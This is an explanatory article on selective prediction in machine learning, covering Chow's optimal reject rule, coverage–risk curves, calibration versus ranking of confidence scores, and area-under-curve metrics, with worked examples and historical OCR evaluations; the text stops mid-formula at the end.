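# Selective prediction and coverage–risk curves: choosing when an AI system should abstain

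## What it means for a model to abstain

Selective prediction is the area of machine learning concerned with models that can decline to answer. An ordinary classifier, such as a program that sorts chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, labels every input, even when it does little better than a coin toss. A selective predictor can abstain, which means withholding an answer that is likely to be wrong. The idea is nearly as old as machine classification. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest studies. Older papers use the term "reject option" for the ability to abstain.

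Abstaining is most appealing where mistakes have serious consequences. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, mentions medical diagnosis and engineering, where a model could answer the cases it handles well and leave the few others to a human expert. But some of the answers a model withholds would have been right, and a model that answers nothing makes no errors. An evaluation should therefore measure how much usefulness a system loses for each reduction in error. The result may not hold for agents, which are AI systems that act in many steps and abstain by stopping partway or handing control to a person.

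### The parts of a selective predictor

El-Yaniv and Wiener define a selective classifier as a pair of functions, (f, g). The first, f, is an ordinary classifier. The selection function g takes an input x and returns the probability that the system outputs f(x) instead of abstaining. In most practical systems this choice is deterministic, so g returns either 0 or 1. Designers usually build such a g by giving each prediction a confidence score and setting a threshold. The system answers if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. For a neural network, the score is often the softmax response, which is the largest probability the network assigns to any possible label. The score does not have to be a probability, and could instead be the level of agreement among several models.

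Two quantities describe how such a pair behaves. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers:

Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

Selective risk is the average loss on the answered cases:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

E stands for the average over the cases the system will meet, X for the input, Y for the correct answer, and ℓ for the loss, which in the simplest setting is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Multiplying the loss by g removes the withheld cases from the sum, and dividing by coverage turns what remains into an average over the answered cases. When answers are simply right or wrong, selective risk is therefore the error rate among the answers the system gives. If g equals 1 everywhere, it is the ordinary error rate. If g equals 0 everywhere, the formula divides zero by zero, so its value has to be set by convention; *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective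 Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets the accuracy to zero in that case.

The numerator of the second formula is the unconditional error rate, the share of all cases that the system both answers and gets wrong. It equals coverage times selective risk. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call it "generalized risk" and explain when to use each measure. Selective risk, the chance of an error given that the system answered, is the right measure for a patient whose scan the system has already read. The unconditional rate applies before anyone knows whether the system will answer, and gives the chance that the next scan receives a wrong reading that nobody flags.

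Coverage and selective risk don't measure the fallback, which is whatever happens after the system abstains. There may be no fallback, or it may be a stronger model or a person. An abstention is a deferral when a named party, usually a person, takes over the case. A system with low selective risk can still serve its users badly if the people who receive the hard cases get most of them wrong.

### Ten answers

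Suppose a model has answered ten questions with confidences .99, .97, .95, .90, .85, .80, .70, .60, .55 and .50, and the 4th, 7th, 9th and 10th answers are wrong. In each row of the table, the threshold is one of these confidences, and the system gives every answer with at least that confidence.

| Threshold | Answer at this confidence | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Unconditional error rate |
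|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .99 | right | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| .97 | right | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| .95 | right | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| .90 | wrong | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| .85 | right | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| .80 | right | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| .70 | wrong | 7 | 2 | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| .60 | right | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| .55 | wrong | 9 | 3 | 90% | 33% | 30% |
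| .50 | wrong | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Answering all ten questions gives a selective risk of 40%. A threshold of .80 withholds four answers, three of them wrong, and leaves one error among the other six. If nothing replaces the withheld answers, the system avoids three errors but loses one correct answer, which looks like a good trade in most settings. Whether it is the best available trade depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Chow's rule can be used to find the best trade when that comparison and the probabilities are known.

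Raising the threshold further, to .90, makes the system withhold two more answers, both correct, and selective risk rises to one in four. The unconditional error rate stays at 10%. Raising the threshold can never increase that rate, because withholding an answer cannot create an error. It can increase selective risk, because withholding answers also shrinks the denominator, which is the number of questions answered.

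The coverage–risk curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. For these ten answers, the risk stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25%, falls to 17%, jumps to 29%, falls to 25% and then rises to 40%. The curve is jagged because right answers move the risk gradually and wrong answers make it jump. If the system has given k answers with e errors, one more right answer moves the selective risk from e/k to e/(k + 1), while one more wrong answer moves it to (e + 1)/(k + 1). The jump is large when k is small. The error at .90 raises the risk by 25 percentage points, and the error at .50 raises it by less than 7.

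The error at .90 also stays in the count at every lower threshold, so a single mistake made with high confidence weighs heavily on selective risk. Traub and colleagues object to this property when people use the curve to compare methods. In the unconditional error rate, each of the four mistakes adds one tenth, regardless of its confidence rank.

The table is too small to show that .90 is a worse threshold than .80 for this model in general. If the fourth answer had been right, a threshold of .90 would have produced no errors. With a thousand test questions the curve is still jagged, but at the 400th answer one more error raises it by at most a quarter of a percentage point. According to Rabanser and Papernot, the noise from a finite test set is on the order of one over the square root of the set's size, so halving the noise takes about four times as many cases.

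### Calibration and ranking

When people say that a model can abstain well if its confidence is "good", they often don't distinguish between calibration and ranking, and a score can have one without the other. A score is calibrated if, at every level, the stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, so that 80% of the answers given with confidence 0.8 are correct. A score ranks well if right answers tend to receive higher scores than wrong ones. Much of the literature calls this second property discrimination and usually measures it by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for a random order. The ten answers above form 24 pairs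 of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Their calibration looks poor, since the average confidence is 0.78 and only 60% of the answers are right.

If the model instead gives each of the same ten answers a score of .60, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten are right, but no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The system can only answer all ten, with a risk of 40%, or answer none. If the six right answers score .99 and the four wrong ones .98, the scores are badly calibrated, since every answer given with 98% confidence is wrong, but they are ideal for deciding when to abstain. A threshold of .985 keeps all six right answers and withholds all four errors.

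In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the constant score of .60 to make the same point about language models. Milder versions of both cases appear in data. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model's confidence scores for its right and wrong answers overlapped heavily on some datasets. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, the scores differed visibly from the observed rate of correct answers. The paper warns against reading them as probabilities, but notes that such scores can still be useful for placing errors near the front of the review queue.

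The coverage–risk curve depends only on how the confidence scores rank the cases. If every confidence in the table and every threshold were halved, the system would give exactly the same answers. The same holds for any rescaling that keeps the order, which is why Rabanser and Papernot doubt that recalibrating a model's scores will do much to improve its abstentions. Hendrickx and colleagues also report that an accurate ranking is often enough. Calibration matters when somebody reads the score as a probability, or calculates the threshold from costs instead of finding it by trial on test cases.

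Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with near-perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71 for ranking right answers above wrong ones. To reduce wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all cases, the system had to discard 52% of its right answers. The 5% is an unconditional error rate, which includes the questions the system declines to answer, so it is lower than the error rate among the answers a user sees. Of every hundred questions, the system still answers about 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, so roughly one in eight of the answers a user sees is wrong.

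In the published work reviewed on factual question answering, AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85, about 28% of right answers were still lost, and the loss dropped below 5% only at 0.95 and above. These percentages depend on the shapes assumed for the two sets of scores, and a real model with the same AUROC could do better or worse at a particular threshold. But regardless of those shapes, it seems that no threshold can remove wrong answers without also removing right answers that have the same scores.

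### Reasons for withholding an answer

A low score can have different causes, and some risky inputs do not produce a low score. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. An input is ambiguous when it falls in a region where the model cannot recover the relation between input and answer. Two classes may overlap there, perhaps because a measurement that would distinguish them is missing, or the model may be too simple, as when it fits a straight line to a curved boundary. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. An unfamiliar input is unlike anything in the training data. It can come from a broken sensor, a slow change in the population the model serves, or an adversary who builds inputs to mislead the model.

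Common confidence scores detect ambiguous inputs but can completely miss unfamiliar ones. Most classifiers learn only how likely each label is for a given input, not how likely the input itself is. A network trained to tell cats from dogs has to divide its probability between the two even when the picture shows a lorry, and if the lorry lies far out on the dog side of the boundary, the score may well be 0.99. Detecting the lorry takes a separate check, such as measuring how densely the training examples lie around the new input. A coverage–risk curve drawn from cats and dogs alone doesn't show how the system handles lorries, so Hendrickx and colleagues ask for test sets that contain the kinds of input on which the system should abstain.

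*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, lists three grounds for declining: a defect in the query, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values. The third is specific to language models and has nothing to do with error. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates each ground with a pair of near-identical requests. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous unless the user specifies the 2006 film. The question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* has an answer, but the same question about *Starlight Reverie* has none because that novel does not exist. A model may refuse to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, while a tutorial on planning a week's meals is harmless.

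In the lock example, unlike the others, the model may be able to describe the procedure correctly and with high confidence, but it declines because of a policy about what it should help with. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) studies refusals in training data and in model behaviour, and similarly sorts them by whether the model cannot answer or should not. Selective prediction concerns the first kind.

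The three kinds of abstention may be less separate inside models than they are in theory. Itai and colleagues found that the internal patterns behind them share a component in two small language models, of roughly three and four billion parameters. If larger models also have this component, training a model to refuse more harmful requests could change how often it admits to not knowing something, though the experiment did not test training.

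The distinction between policy refusals and abstentions affects measurement. If a model refuses 10% of requests on policy grounds and an evaluator counts those refusals as abstentions, coverage cannot exceed 90%, however low the threshold, and the lost coverage does not reduce error.

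## Chow's rule: the best threshold when costs and probabilities are known

C. K. Chow worked for Burroughs, a maker of office machines, and wanted a machine to read figures printed on cheques in magnetic ink. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a system in which a read head turns the shape of each character into an electrical signal. The machine compares voltages sampled from that signal with the voltages each possible character would produce. Worn print and electrical noise distort the signal, so the best match may be the wrong character.

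Chow treated abstaining as another possible decision with its own cost, rather than using a rule of thumb for ambiguous signals, such as abstaining whenever the second-best match comes close to the best. The machine calculates the expected cost of every decision, given the signal, and chooses the one with the lowest. Different mistakes may have different costs, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9.

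The name "Chow's rule" now refers to the special case in which all errors cost the same. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) examines how errors and abstentions trade off under this rule. Agrawala (1977) reprints it together with the 1957 paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose that an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. Suppose also that the system knows the true probability of every class, given the input. If it answers with a class of probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost of that answer is 1 − q. The best answer is therefore the most probable class. Call the probability of that class p. The system now has to choose between an expected cost of 1 − p for answering and a certain cost of c for abstaining. It should answer if

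1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, the system answers when the top probability p is at least 0.9. If p equals 1 − c exactly, answering and abstaining have the same expected cost. The average cost over many cases is the average of the individual costs, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost in each case gives the lowest expected average that any rule using the same inputs can reach.

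With n classes, the most probable class has a probability of at least 1/n, so a system never needs to abstain when c is above 1 − 1/n. For two classes, this limit is 0.5.

Right answers may have a cost too. Let W_c, W_e and W_r be the costs of a right answer, an error and an abstention, with the abstention costing more than a right answer and less than an error. Answering costs p·W_c + (1 − p)·W_e on average. Setting this to be no more than W_r and rearranging gives

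1 − p ≤ t, where t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

The fraction t takes the place of c. If a correct machine reading costs a bank $0.02, a clerk's reading $0.12 and a misreading $1.02, then t = (0.12 − 0.02)/(1.02 − 0.02) = 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so the choice of currency makes no difference. Some tests of language models use the same formula with points instead of money.

A single threshold on the top probability is no longer enough if errors have different costs. Suppose a missed disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.5. If a scan is healthy with probability 0.9, the expected cost is 1 for calling it healthy and 0.9 for calling it diseased, so the system should abstain. If a scan is diseased with probability 0.9, calling it diseased has an expected cost of only 0.1, so the system should answer, even though the top probability is the same. Chow's general method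 of comparing expected costs still works, and here it gives a threshold of 0.95 for "healthy" and 0.5 for "diseased".

### Two bell curves

Suppose a system has to sort cases into two equally common classes using a single measurement x. In the plus class, x follows a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1. In the minus class, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is also 1. The better guess is plus when x is positive and minus when it is negative. A plus case gives a negative x when it falls more than one standard deviation below its mean, which happens 15.9% of the time. By symmetry, minus cases give a positive x equally often, so a system that always answers is wrong in 15.9% of cases.

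To apply Chow's rule, the measurement first has to become a probability. The ratio of the heights of the two curves at x is e^(2x), so the top class probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|)).

The condition p ≥ 1 − c then becomes

|x| ≥ ½ ln((1 − c)/c).

For c = 0.3 the right-hand side is ½ ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.424, so the system abstains when x lies between −0.424 and +0.424. It misclassifies a plus case if x falls below −0.424, which is 1.424 standard deviations below the mean. The error rate is therefore Φ(−1.424) = 7.7%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The share of plus cases below the upper limit of +0.424 is Φ(−0.576) = 28.2%, and subtracting the 7.7% leaves an abstention rate of 20.5%. Both rates are the same for minus cases. For c = 0.1 the limit is ½ ln 9 = 1.099, and the same steps give Φ(−2.099) = 1.8% errors and Φ(0.099) − Φ(−2.099) = 52.1% abstentions.

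| Rule | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0% | 15.9% |
| c = 0.3 | 71.8% | 7.7% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| c = 0.1 | 46.1% | 1.8% | 52.1% | 3.7% |

At c = 0.3 the average cost per case is 0.077 + 0.3 × 0.205 = 0.139, compared with 0.159 for always answering. This is a modest reduction for leaving a fifth of the cases unanswered. At c = 0.1 the average cost falls to 0.070, less than half the cost of always answering.

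For a given c, both rates depend only on the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, which is 2 here. Better measurements increase this distance. If the system averaged four independent measurements of each case, the standard deviation would halve and the distance would become 4. With c = 0.1, the abstention rate would then fall from 52.1% to 6.8% and the error rate from 1.8% to 0.5%. The system can collect such evidence after it abstains. Chow (1970) mentions rescanning the character and manual inspection as ways to handle a rejected case.

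### The exchange rate between errors and abstentions

Chow's 1970 paper relates the unconditional error rate E to the abstention rate A. At the threshold, a case has a chance of error of exactly c. If the designer tightens the rule slightly and withholds 100 more cases from this margin, the system avoids 100c errors and loses 100(1 − c) right answers. In symbols,

dE/dA = −c.

The bell-curve example is consistent with this. Going from always answering to c = 0.3 avoids 8.1 points of error for 20.5 points of abstention, or 0.40 errors per abstention, which is between the rates of 0.5 at the start of that range and 0.3 at its end. Going on to c = 0.1 avoids 5.9 points of error for 31.6 points of abstention, or 0.19 errors per abstention. The first abstentions therefore avoid the most errors, and avoiding each further error means withholding more correct answers than the last.

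Adding up these small steps from zero gives the error rate itself:

E(c) = −∫₀ᶜ u dA(u).

The minus sign is needed because A falls as u, the permitted chance of error, rises. The formula sorts the answered cases by their chance of error and adds up those chances. A designer can therefore calculate the error rate from the abstention rates, without finding out which answers were wrong. Chow saw this as a practical advantage, since finding errors usually took human inspection, while the machine could count its own abstentions. But the calculation uses the system's own probabilities, so if they are too optimistic, the calculated error rate will be too low. Chow also suggested using the relation as a check, by comparing the trade-off predicted from the assumed distributions with the one the system shows on data.

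Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate Chow's set-up and show that the abstention rate A is at most E₀/c, where E₀ is the error rate of a system that always answers. Every withheld case has a chance of error above c, so answering those cases would contribute at least c·A to the error rate, and this contribution can't exceed E₀. For the bell curves with c = 0.3, the limit is 0.159/0.3 = 53%, far above the actual 20.5%. With c = 0.1, it exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. Hellman and Raviv use the limit to show that the abstention rate shrinks exponentially as independent observations of the same case accumulate.

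### Fixing the coverage or the risk instead

Chow's rule needs a value for c, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, point out is difficult to state when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as harm to patients and hours of a doctor's time. Two other versions of the problem don't require c. In the fixed-coverage version, the designer sets a minimum share of cases the system must answer and looks for the lowest selective risk. In the fixed-risk version, the designer sets a maximum selective risk and looks for the highest coverage.

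Franc and colleagues prove that all three versions have a solution of the same form. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, gives it if that loss is below a threshold, and abstains if the loss is above it. For right-or-wrong answers the expected loss is the chance of error, 1 − p, so this is Chow's rule with a different way of finding the threshold. They also prove that if the designer has to use an imperfect classifier, the best selection function for it is still a threshold on its expected loss for each case.

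At a fixed coverage, a rule that minimizes risk answers the cases with the lowest chance of error first. If a system instead answered a case with a 20% chance of error and withheld an equally common case with a 10% chance, swapping the two would lower the risk without changing coverage.

In the fixed-risk version, the permitted risk is an average over the answered cases, while the threshold is the highest chance of error allowed on any one of them. Most answered cases are safer than the marginal one, so their average risk is below the threshold. In the bell-curve example, a designer who permits a selective risk of 10% can let the system answer every case with a chance of error up to about 31%, for a coverage of about 81%. A designer who mistakenly uses 10% as the threshold gets a coverage of 48% and a selective risk of 3.7%, so the system abstains much more often than it needs to.

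The theorem has a further clause for cases exactly at the threshold, where the system may have to answer only a random share. An example from Chow's 1970 paper shows why. Two classes are equally common, with measurements spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one and between 0.5 and 2.5 for the other. The overlap between 0.5 and 1 contains 37.5% of all cases, each with a one-in-three chance of error. With a plain threshold, the system can only answer all of these cases, with an overall error rate of 12.5%, or none of them, with no errors. To reach 80% coverage, it has to answer everything outside the overlap and a random 47% of the cases inside it. The clause makes little difference when scores are continuous and rarely tie.

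The two versions without c still imply a value for it. A designer who requires 79.5% coverage in the bell-curve example gets the same system as one who sets c = 0.3, and has in effect accepted that one error is as bad as 3.3 abstentions. The versions no longer produce the same system when the cases change. Suppose the measurement deteriorates, moving the means to +0.5 and −0.5, and the designer knows this and recalculates the threshold.

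| What the designer holds fixed | Abstains | Wrong, of all cases | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention cost of 0.3 | 54.7% | 8.9% | 19.6% |
| Coverage of 79.5% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 26.9% |
| Selective risk of 9.7% | 90% | 1.0% | 9.7% |

All three rows describe the same system before the change. Afterwards, a system with fixed coverage lets the errors through, while one with fixed risk abstains on almost every input. Which result is better depends on the costs, so a designer who fixes coverage or risk instead of c should probably still calculate the c that choice implies.

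### When the probabilities are wrong

Everything so far assumes that the true class probabilities are known, but real systems only estimate them. The designer can correct for some estimation errors by moving the threshold. Suppose that a model for the original two bell curves is overconfident and reports p = 1/(1 + e^(−4|x|)), with a 4 instead of the correct 2. With c = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.70, it abstains on only 10% of cases and errs on 11.3%. But the rescaling doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence, so raising the threshold to 0.845 restores the best rule exactly.

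A misestimate that favours one class changes the ranking in a way that no single threshold can correct. If the model wrongly estimates that 60% of cases are plus, a threshold of 0.70 makes it answer plus when x is at least 0.22 and minus only when x is at most −0.63. The abstention region shifts towards the minus side. It still contains 20.5% of cases, but the error rate rises from 7.7% to 8.1% because the model now accepts some doubtful plus answers and withholds safer minus answers. Separate thresholds of 0.78 for plus and 0.61 for minus put both limits back at 0.424 from the centre.

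Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, propose a general form of this remedy, with a separate threshold for each class. They state that for any abstention rate, some set of class thresholds gives accuracy on the answered cases at least as high as Chow's single threshold does, and they refer to an internal report for the proof. This is unsurprising, since a designer can always set all the class thresholds to the same value. The method's usefulness depends on how often the accuracy is higher and whether a designer can find the right thresholds from data.

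The experiment by Fumera and colleagues gives only weak evidence on this. It used 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell, England. Two classifiers, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network, had to label pixels as sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. A search procedure raised the class thresholds step by step, each time choosing the change that gained the most accuracy per extra abstention. At abstention rates up to 20%, separate thresholds gave both classifiers higher accuracy than a single threshold. But they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels they used to compare the two rules. A rule with five adjustable thresholds can fit chance patterns in a test set better than a rule with one, so some of the gain might disappear on new pixels.

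### Who can state the cost of abstaining

A bank can work out c from a clerk's wages and the price of correcting a misread cheque. A hospital would have to weigh a missed tumour against a second reading by a radiologist, and the hospital, the radiologist and the patient might not agree on the value.

Setting c too low gives errors too much weight relative to abstentions. If abstentions do have a cost, this can make the system perform worse than one that never abstains. Suppose the true abstention cost in the original bell-curve example is 0.3 but the designer sets c to 0.1. The system abstains on 52.1% of cases, and its average cost is 0.018 + 0.3 × 0.521 = 0.174, compared with 0.159 for never abstaining. The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. If the true cost is 0.1 and the designer sets c to 0.3, the average cost is 0.098, which is above the best possible 0.070 but well below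 0.159.

Costs can also differ from case to case. Suppose that a clerk's reading costs 50 cents more than a correct machine reading on any cheque, and that a misreading costs $5 more on a small cheque and $500 more on a large one. Then t is 0.1 for the small cheque and 0.001 for the large one. A machine reading with 99% confidence is good enough for the small cheque, but the large one should go to the clerk. Chow's argument still holds because it compares costs only within a single case. But the designer now needs a threshold for each kind of cheque, and ranking by confidence alone no longer gives the best order for withholding answers.

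The cost of abstaining, c, can also depend on the number of abstentions. If the clerk can read 200 cheques a day, the 201st has to wait until the next day, and abstaining on it may cost much more than abstaining on the first. A fixed coverage then describes the problem better than a fixed c, because the bank knows the clerk's capacity. If the clerk is more likely to misread some cheques than others, c also varies with the chance of error, even if every misreading costs the same.

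## What a coverage–risk curve shows, and how it is summarised

To draw a coverage–risk curve, an evaluator needs a trained model, a confidence score and labelled test cases not used in training. The model answers every case, and the evaluator sorts the answers from highest to lowest confidence. If the first k of n answers contain e errors, the curve has a point at coverage k/n and selective risk e/k. The evaluator has to accept or reject answers with the same score together, because no threshold can separate them.

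The loss can take values other than 0 and 1. For programs that outline objects in images, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) suggests one minus the Dice score, which measures how much the predicted outline overlaps the true one. A nearly correct outline then has a smaller loss than a useless one.

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a neural network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, using the softmax response as the score and 10,000 test images from CIFAR-100. The network is wrong on about 29% of the images if it answers all of them. If it answers only the half it is most confident about, it is wrong on about 6% of those. A perfect score, which would rank every right answer above every wrong one, would keep the risk at zero up to about 71% coverage. The risk would then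 rise to the same 29% at full coverage, because the network answers every image there regardless of rank.

### Reading a price off the curve

A person choosing a threshold usually wants to know how many answers the system must withhold to avoid one error. Selective risk doesn't give this number directly, because its denominator changes with coverage. Multiplying selective risk by coverage gives the unconditional error rate, which can be compared across coverages to find the number. For every 100 CIFAR-100 images, the network makes 29 errors at full coverage and 0.06 × 50 = 3 errors at half coverage. The 50 withheld answers therefore include 26 errors and 24 correct answers, so the system withholds about 1.9 answers for each error it avoids.

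This is an average over a long stretch of the curve. The price at a single point comes from a slope. Written with coverage φ in place of the abstention rate, Chow's relation between errors and abstentions is

dE/dφ = q.

Here E is the unconditional error rate and q is the error probability of the last case accepted. At this point, the system must withhold 1/q answers, on average, to avoid one error. The table gives the figures for the two bell curves used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule.

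| Coverage | Chance of error of the last case, q | Answers per error avoided, 1/q | Unconditional error rate | Selective risk | Slope of selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.34 |
| 79.5% | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.7% | 9.7% | 0.26 |
| 47.9% | 0.1 | 10 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.13 |

On average, going from full coverage to 79.5% costs about 2.5 answers per error avoided, and going on to 47.9% costs about 5.3.

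The last column of the table is a different quantity. Selective risk is R = E/φ, and differentiating it gives

dR/dφ = (q − R)/φ.

Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, derive the same formula in terms of the abstention rate. The slope depends on the difference between the error risk of the last case accepted, q, and the average risk of the accepted cases, R, so it can be zero while abstention is still avoiding errors. If the bell-curve system abstained at random, q would equal R everywhere and selective risk would stay at 15.9% at any coverage, but one in every 6.3 withheld answers would still have been an error. Where the curve is flat, the score does no better than chance, and avoiding one error takes an average of 1/R abstentions.

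With real test cases, the evaluator can't read q off a single step, because the next answer on the list is either right or wrong. The evaluator has to estimate q from a stretch of neighbouring answers. If 12 of the 100 answers just above a threshold are wrong, q is about 0.12, and the system has to withhold about eight answers to avoid one error.

### Choosing a point, with and without a stated cost

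If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c, the average loss per case is E + c(1 − φ), where E is the unconditional error rate and φ is coverage. On a plot of E against φ, points with the same average loss lie on a straight line of slope c. The best point is where the lowest such line touches the curve, and there the curve's slope q equals c.

This also works for scores that are not probabilities. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, suggests calculating the total cost at each threshold on the training data and keeping the threshold with the lowest total. He warns that some scores reach their maximum on every training example, in which case the designer has to hold some examples back.

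The ten answers from the opening section illustrate the procedure, with a penalty of 1 for each error and c for each abstention. The total penalty is 7c for answering three questions, 1 + 4c for six, 2 + 2c for eight and 4 for all ten. Answering three gives the lowest total if c is below 1/3, six if c is between 1/3 and 1/2, eight if c is between 1/2 and 1, and all ten if c is above 1. No value of c makes four answers the best choice, because answering six produces the same single error with two fewer abstentions.

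A designer who chooses to answer six of ten cases because the curve looks good there has implicitly treated an error as being as bad as two to three abstentions, even without stating how bad either is. With many test cases, this range narrows to roughly a single value, 1/q. A doctor who can't put a value on c may still be able to say whether avoiding one misdiagnosis justifies ten unnecessary referrals.

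### Why only the ranking matters

Replacing every score s(x) with h(s(x)), where h is a strictly increasing function, does not change the coverage–risk curve or any number calculated from it. Since s(x) ≥ τ exactly when h(s(x)) ≥ h(τ), the threshold h(τ) on the new scores selects the same cases as τ on the old ones. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which cases the system answers and its losses on them, so every point on the old curve is also on the new one. The same argument with the inverse of h shows that the new curve has no extra points.

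Some recalibration methods can change the order of predictions. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant T before turning them into probabilities, which can reorder the top probabilities only when there are more than two classes. Suppose that for one image the top class leads one other class by 1 unit of raw output and the rest by far more, while for another image it leads ten other classes by 3 units each. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.67, so the first image ranks higher. At T = 0.5 they are 0.88 and 0.98, so the second ranks higher.

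The order can also change when an evaluator merges results from several models, because a score of 0.9 from one model may not mean the same as 0.9 from another. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) splits its data into five parts, each with its own temperature, and notes that a curve drawn from all the predictions together can have an appreciably different area from the average of the five separate curves.

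Calibration does matter for a threshold stated as a probability, such as 0.9 when c is 0.1. Dalitz describes how to apply such a threshold to uncalibrated scores by estimating from data how the score maps to the probability of being right, then converting the threshold to a score.

### Comparing many systems at once

Evaluators compared competing systems in this way long before neural networks dominated the field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored more than 40 programs from over 25 organisations on reading handprinted characters. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, the conference report by Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, plots each program's error rate on the characters it accepted, for abstention rates up to 50%. Most organisations supplied a confidence score for every character, and NIST used only the order of the scores.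 Some supplied a yes-or-no decision on each character, which gives a single point instead of a curve.

Geist and Wilkinson analyse the test on 58,646 digits. They found that one formula with three adjustable numbers described almost all of the curves up to 15% abstention. If r is the abstention rate, the formula for selective risk is

R(r) = [(e₀ − e_min)·exp(−r/r₀) + e_min] / (1 − r).

Here e₀ is the error rate at full coverage, e_min is the floor, and r₀ sets how quickly the error rate falls toward that floor. The next case withheld is therefore wrong with probability (e₀ − e_min)/r₀ · exp(−r/r₀). With the values fitted to IBM's system (e₀ = 0.0349, e_min = 0.0016, r₀ = 0.0523), the number of cases that must be withheld to remove one more error rises quickly as r increases.

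| Abstention rate | Selective risk | Chance that the next withheld answer is wrong | Answers per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 1.5% | 24% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 0.7% | 9% | 10.6 |

The programs used many different methods, and the highest error rate at full coverage was more than 5.5 times the lowest. Yet for all but three of the programs with confidence scores, the initial fall in selective risk was between 53% and 74% of the fall that a perfect ranking would give. Geist and Wilkinson could not tell whether this similarity came from the digits or from a weakness common to the methods.

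One participant made its program's ranking look better than it was by having the program answer many doubtful digits with an illegal character, which was certain to be wrong. At 3% abstention, 90% of the withheld answers were these deliberate errors. The program appeared unusually good at finding its own mistakes only because it had made extra ones that were easy to find. This trick improves any score based on ranking alone, so an evaluation should also report the error rate at full coverage.

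Geist also read the first 10,000 digits himself. He declined to classify 1.22% of them and got 0.35% of the rest wrong, less than a quarter of the lowest machine error rate at the same abstention rate. He was only one reader, and the machines were scored on the whole test, but such a large gap suggests that many of the machines' errors were on legible digits.

### The area under the curve

Researchers often want a single number to compare scores. Geifman and colleagues propose the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which they calculate by averaging selective risk over all n thresholds:

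AURC = (1/n) · Σ eₖ/k, with k running from 1 to n,

where eₖ is the number of errors among the k most confident answers. A lower area is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk of a system whose target coverage somebody picks uniformly at random. For the ten answers the risks add up to 1.886, so the AURC is 0.189.

The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. To separate the two, Geifman and colleagues subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers and call the difference the excess AURC, or E-AURC. With six right answers first and four wrong ones last, the ten answers would have an AURC of 0.113, so their E-AURC is 0.076. For large test sets with an overall error rate r, the perfect value is approximately

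r + (1 − r)·ln(1 − r),

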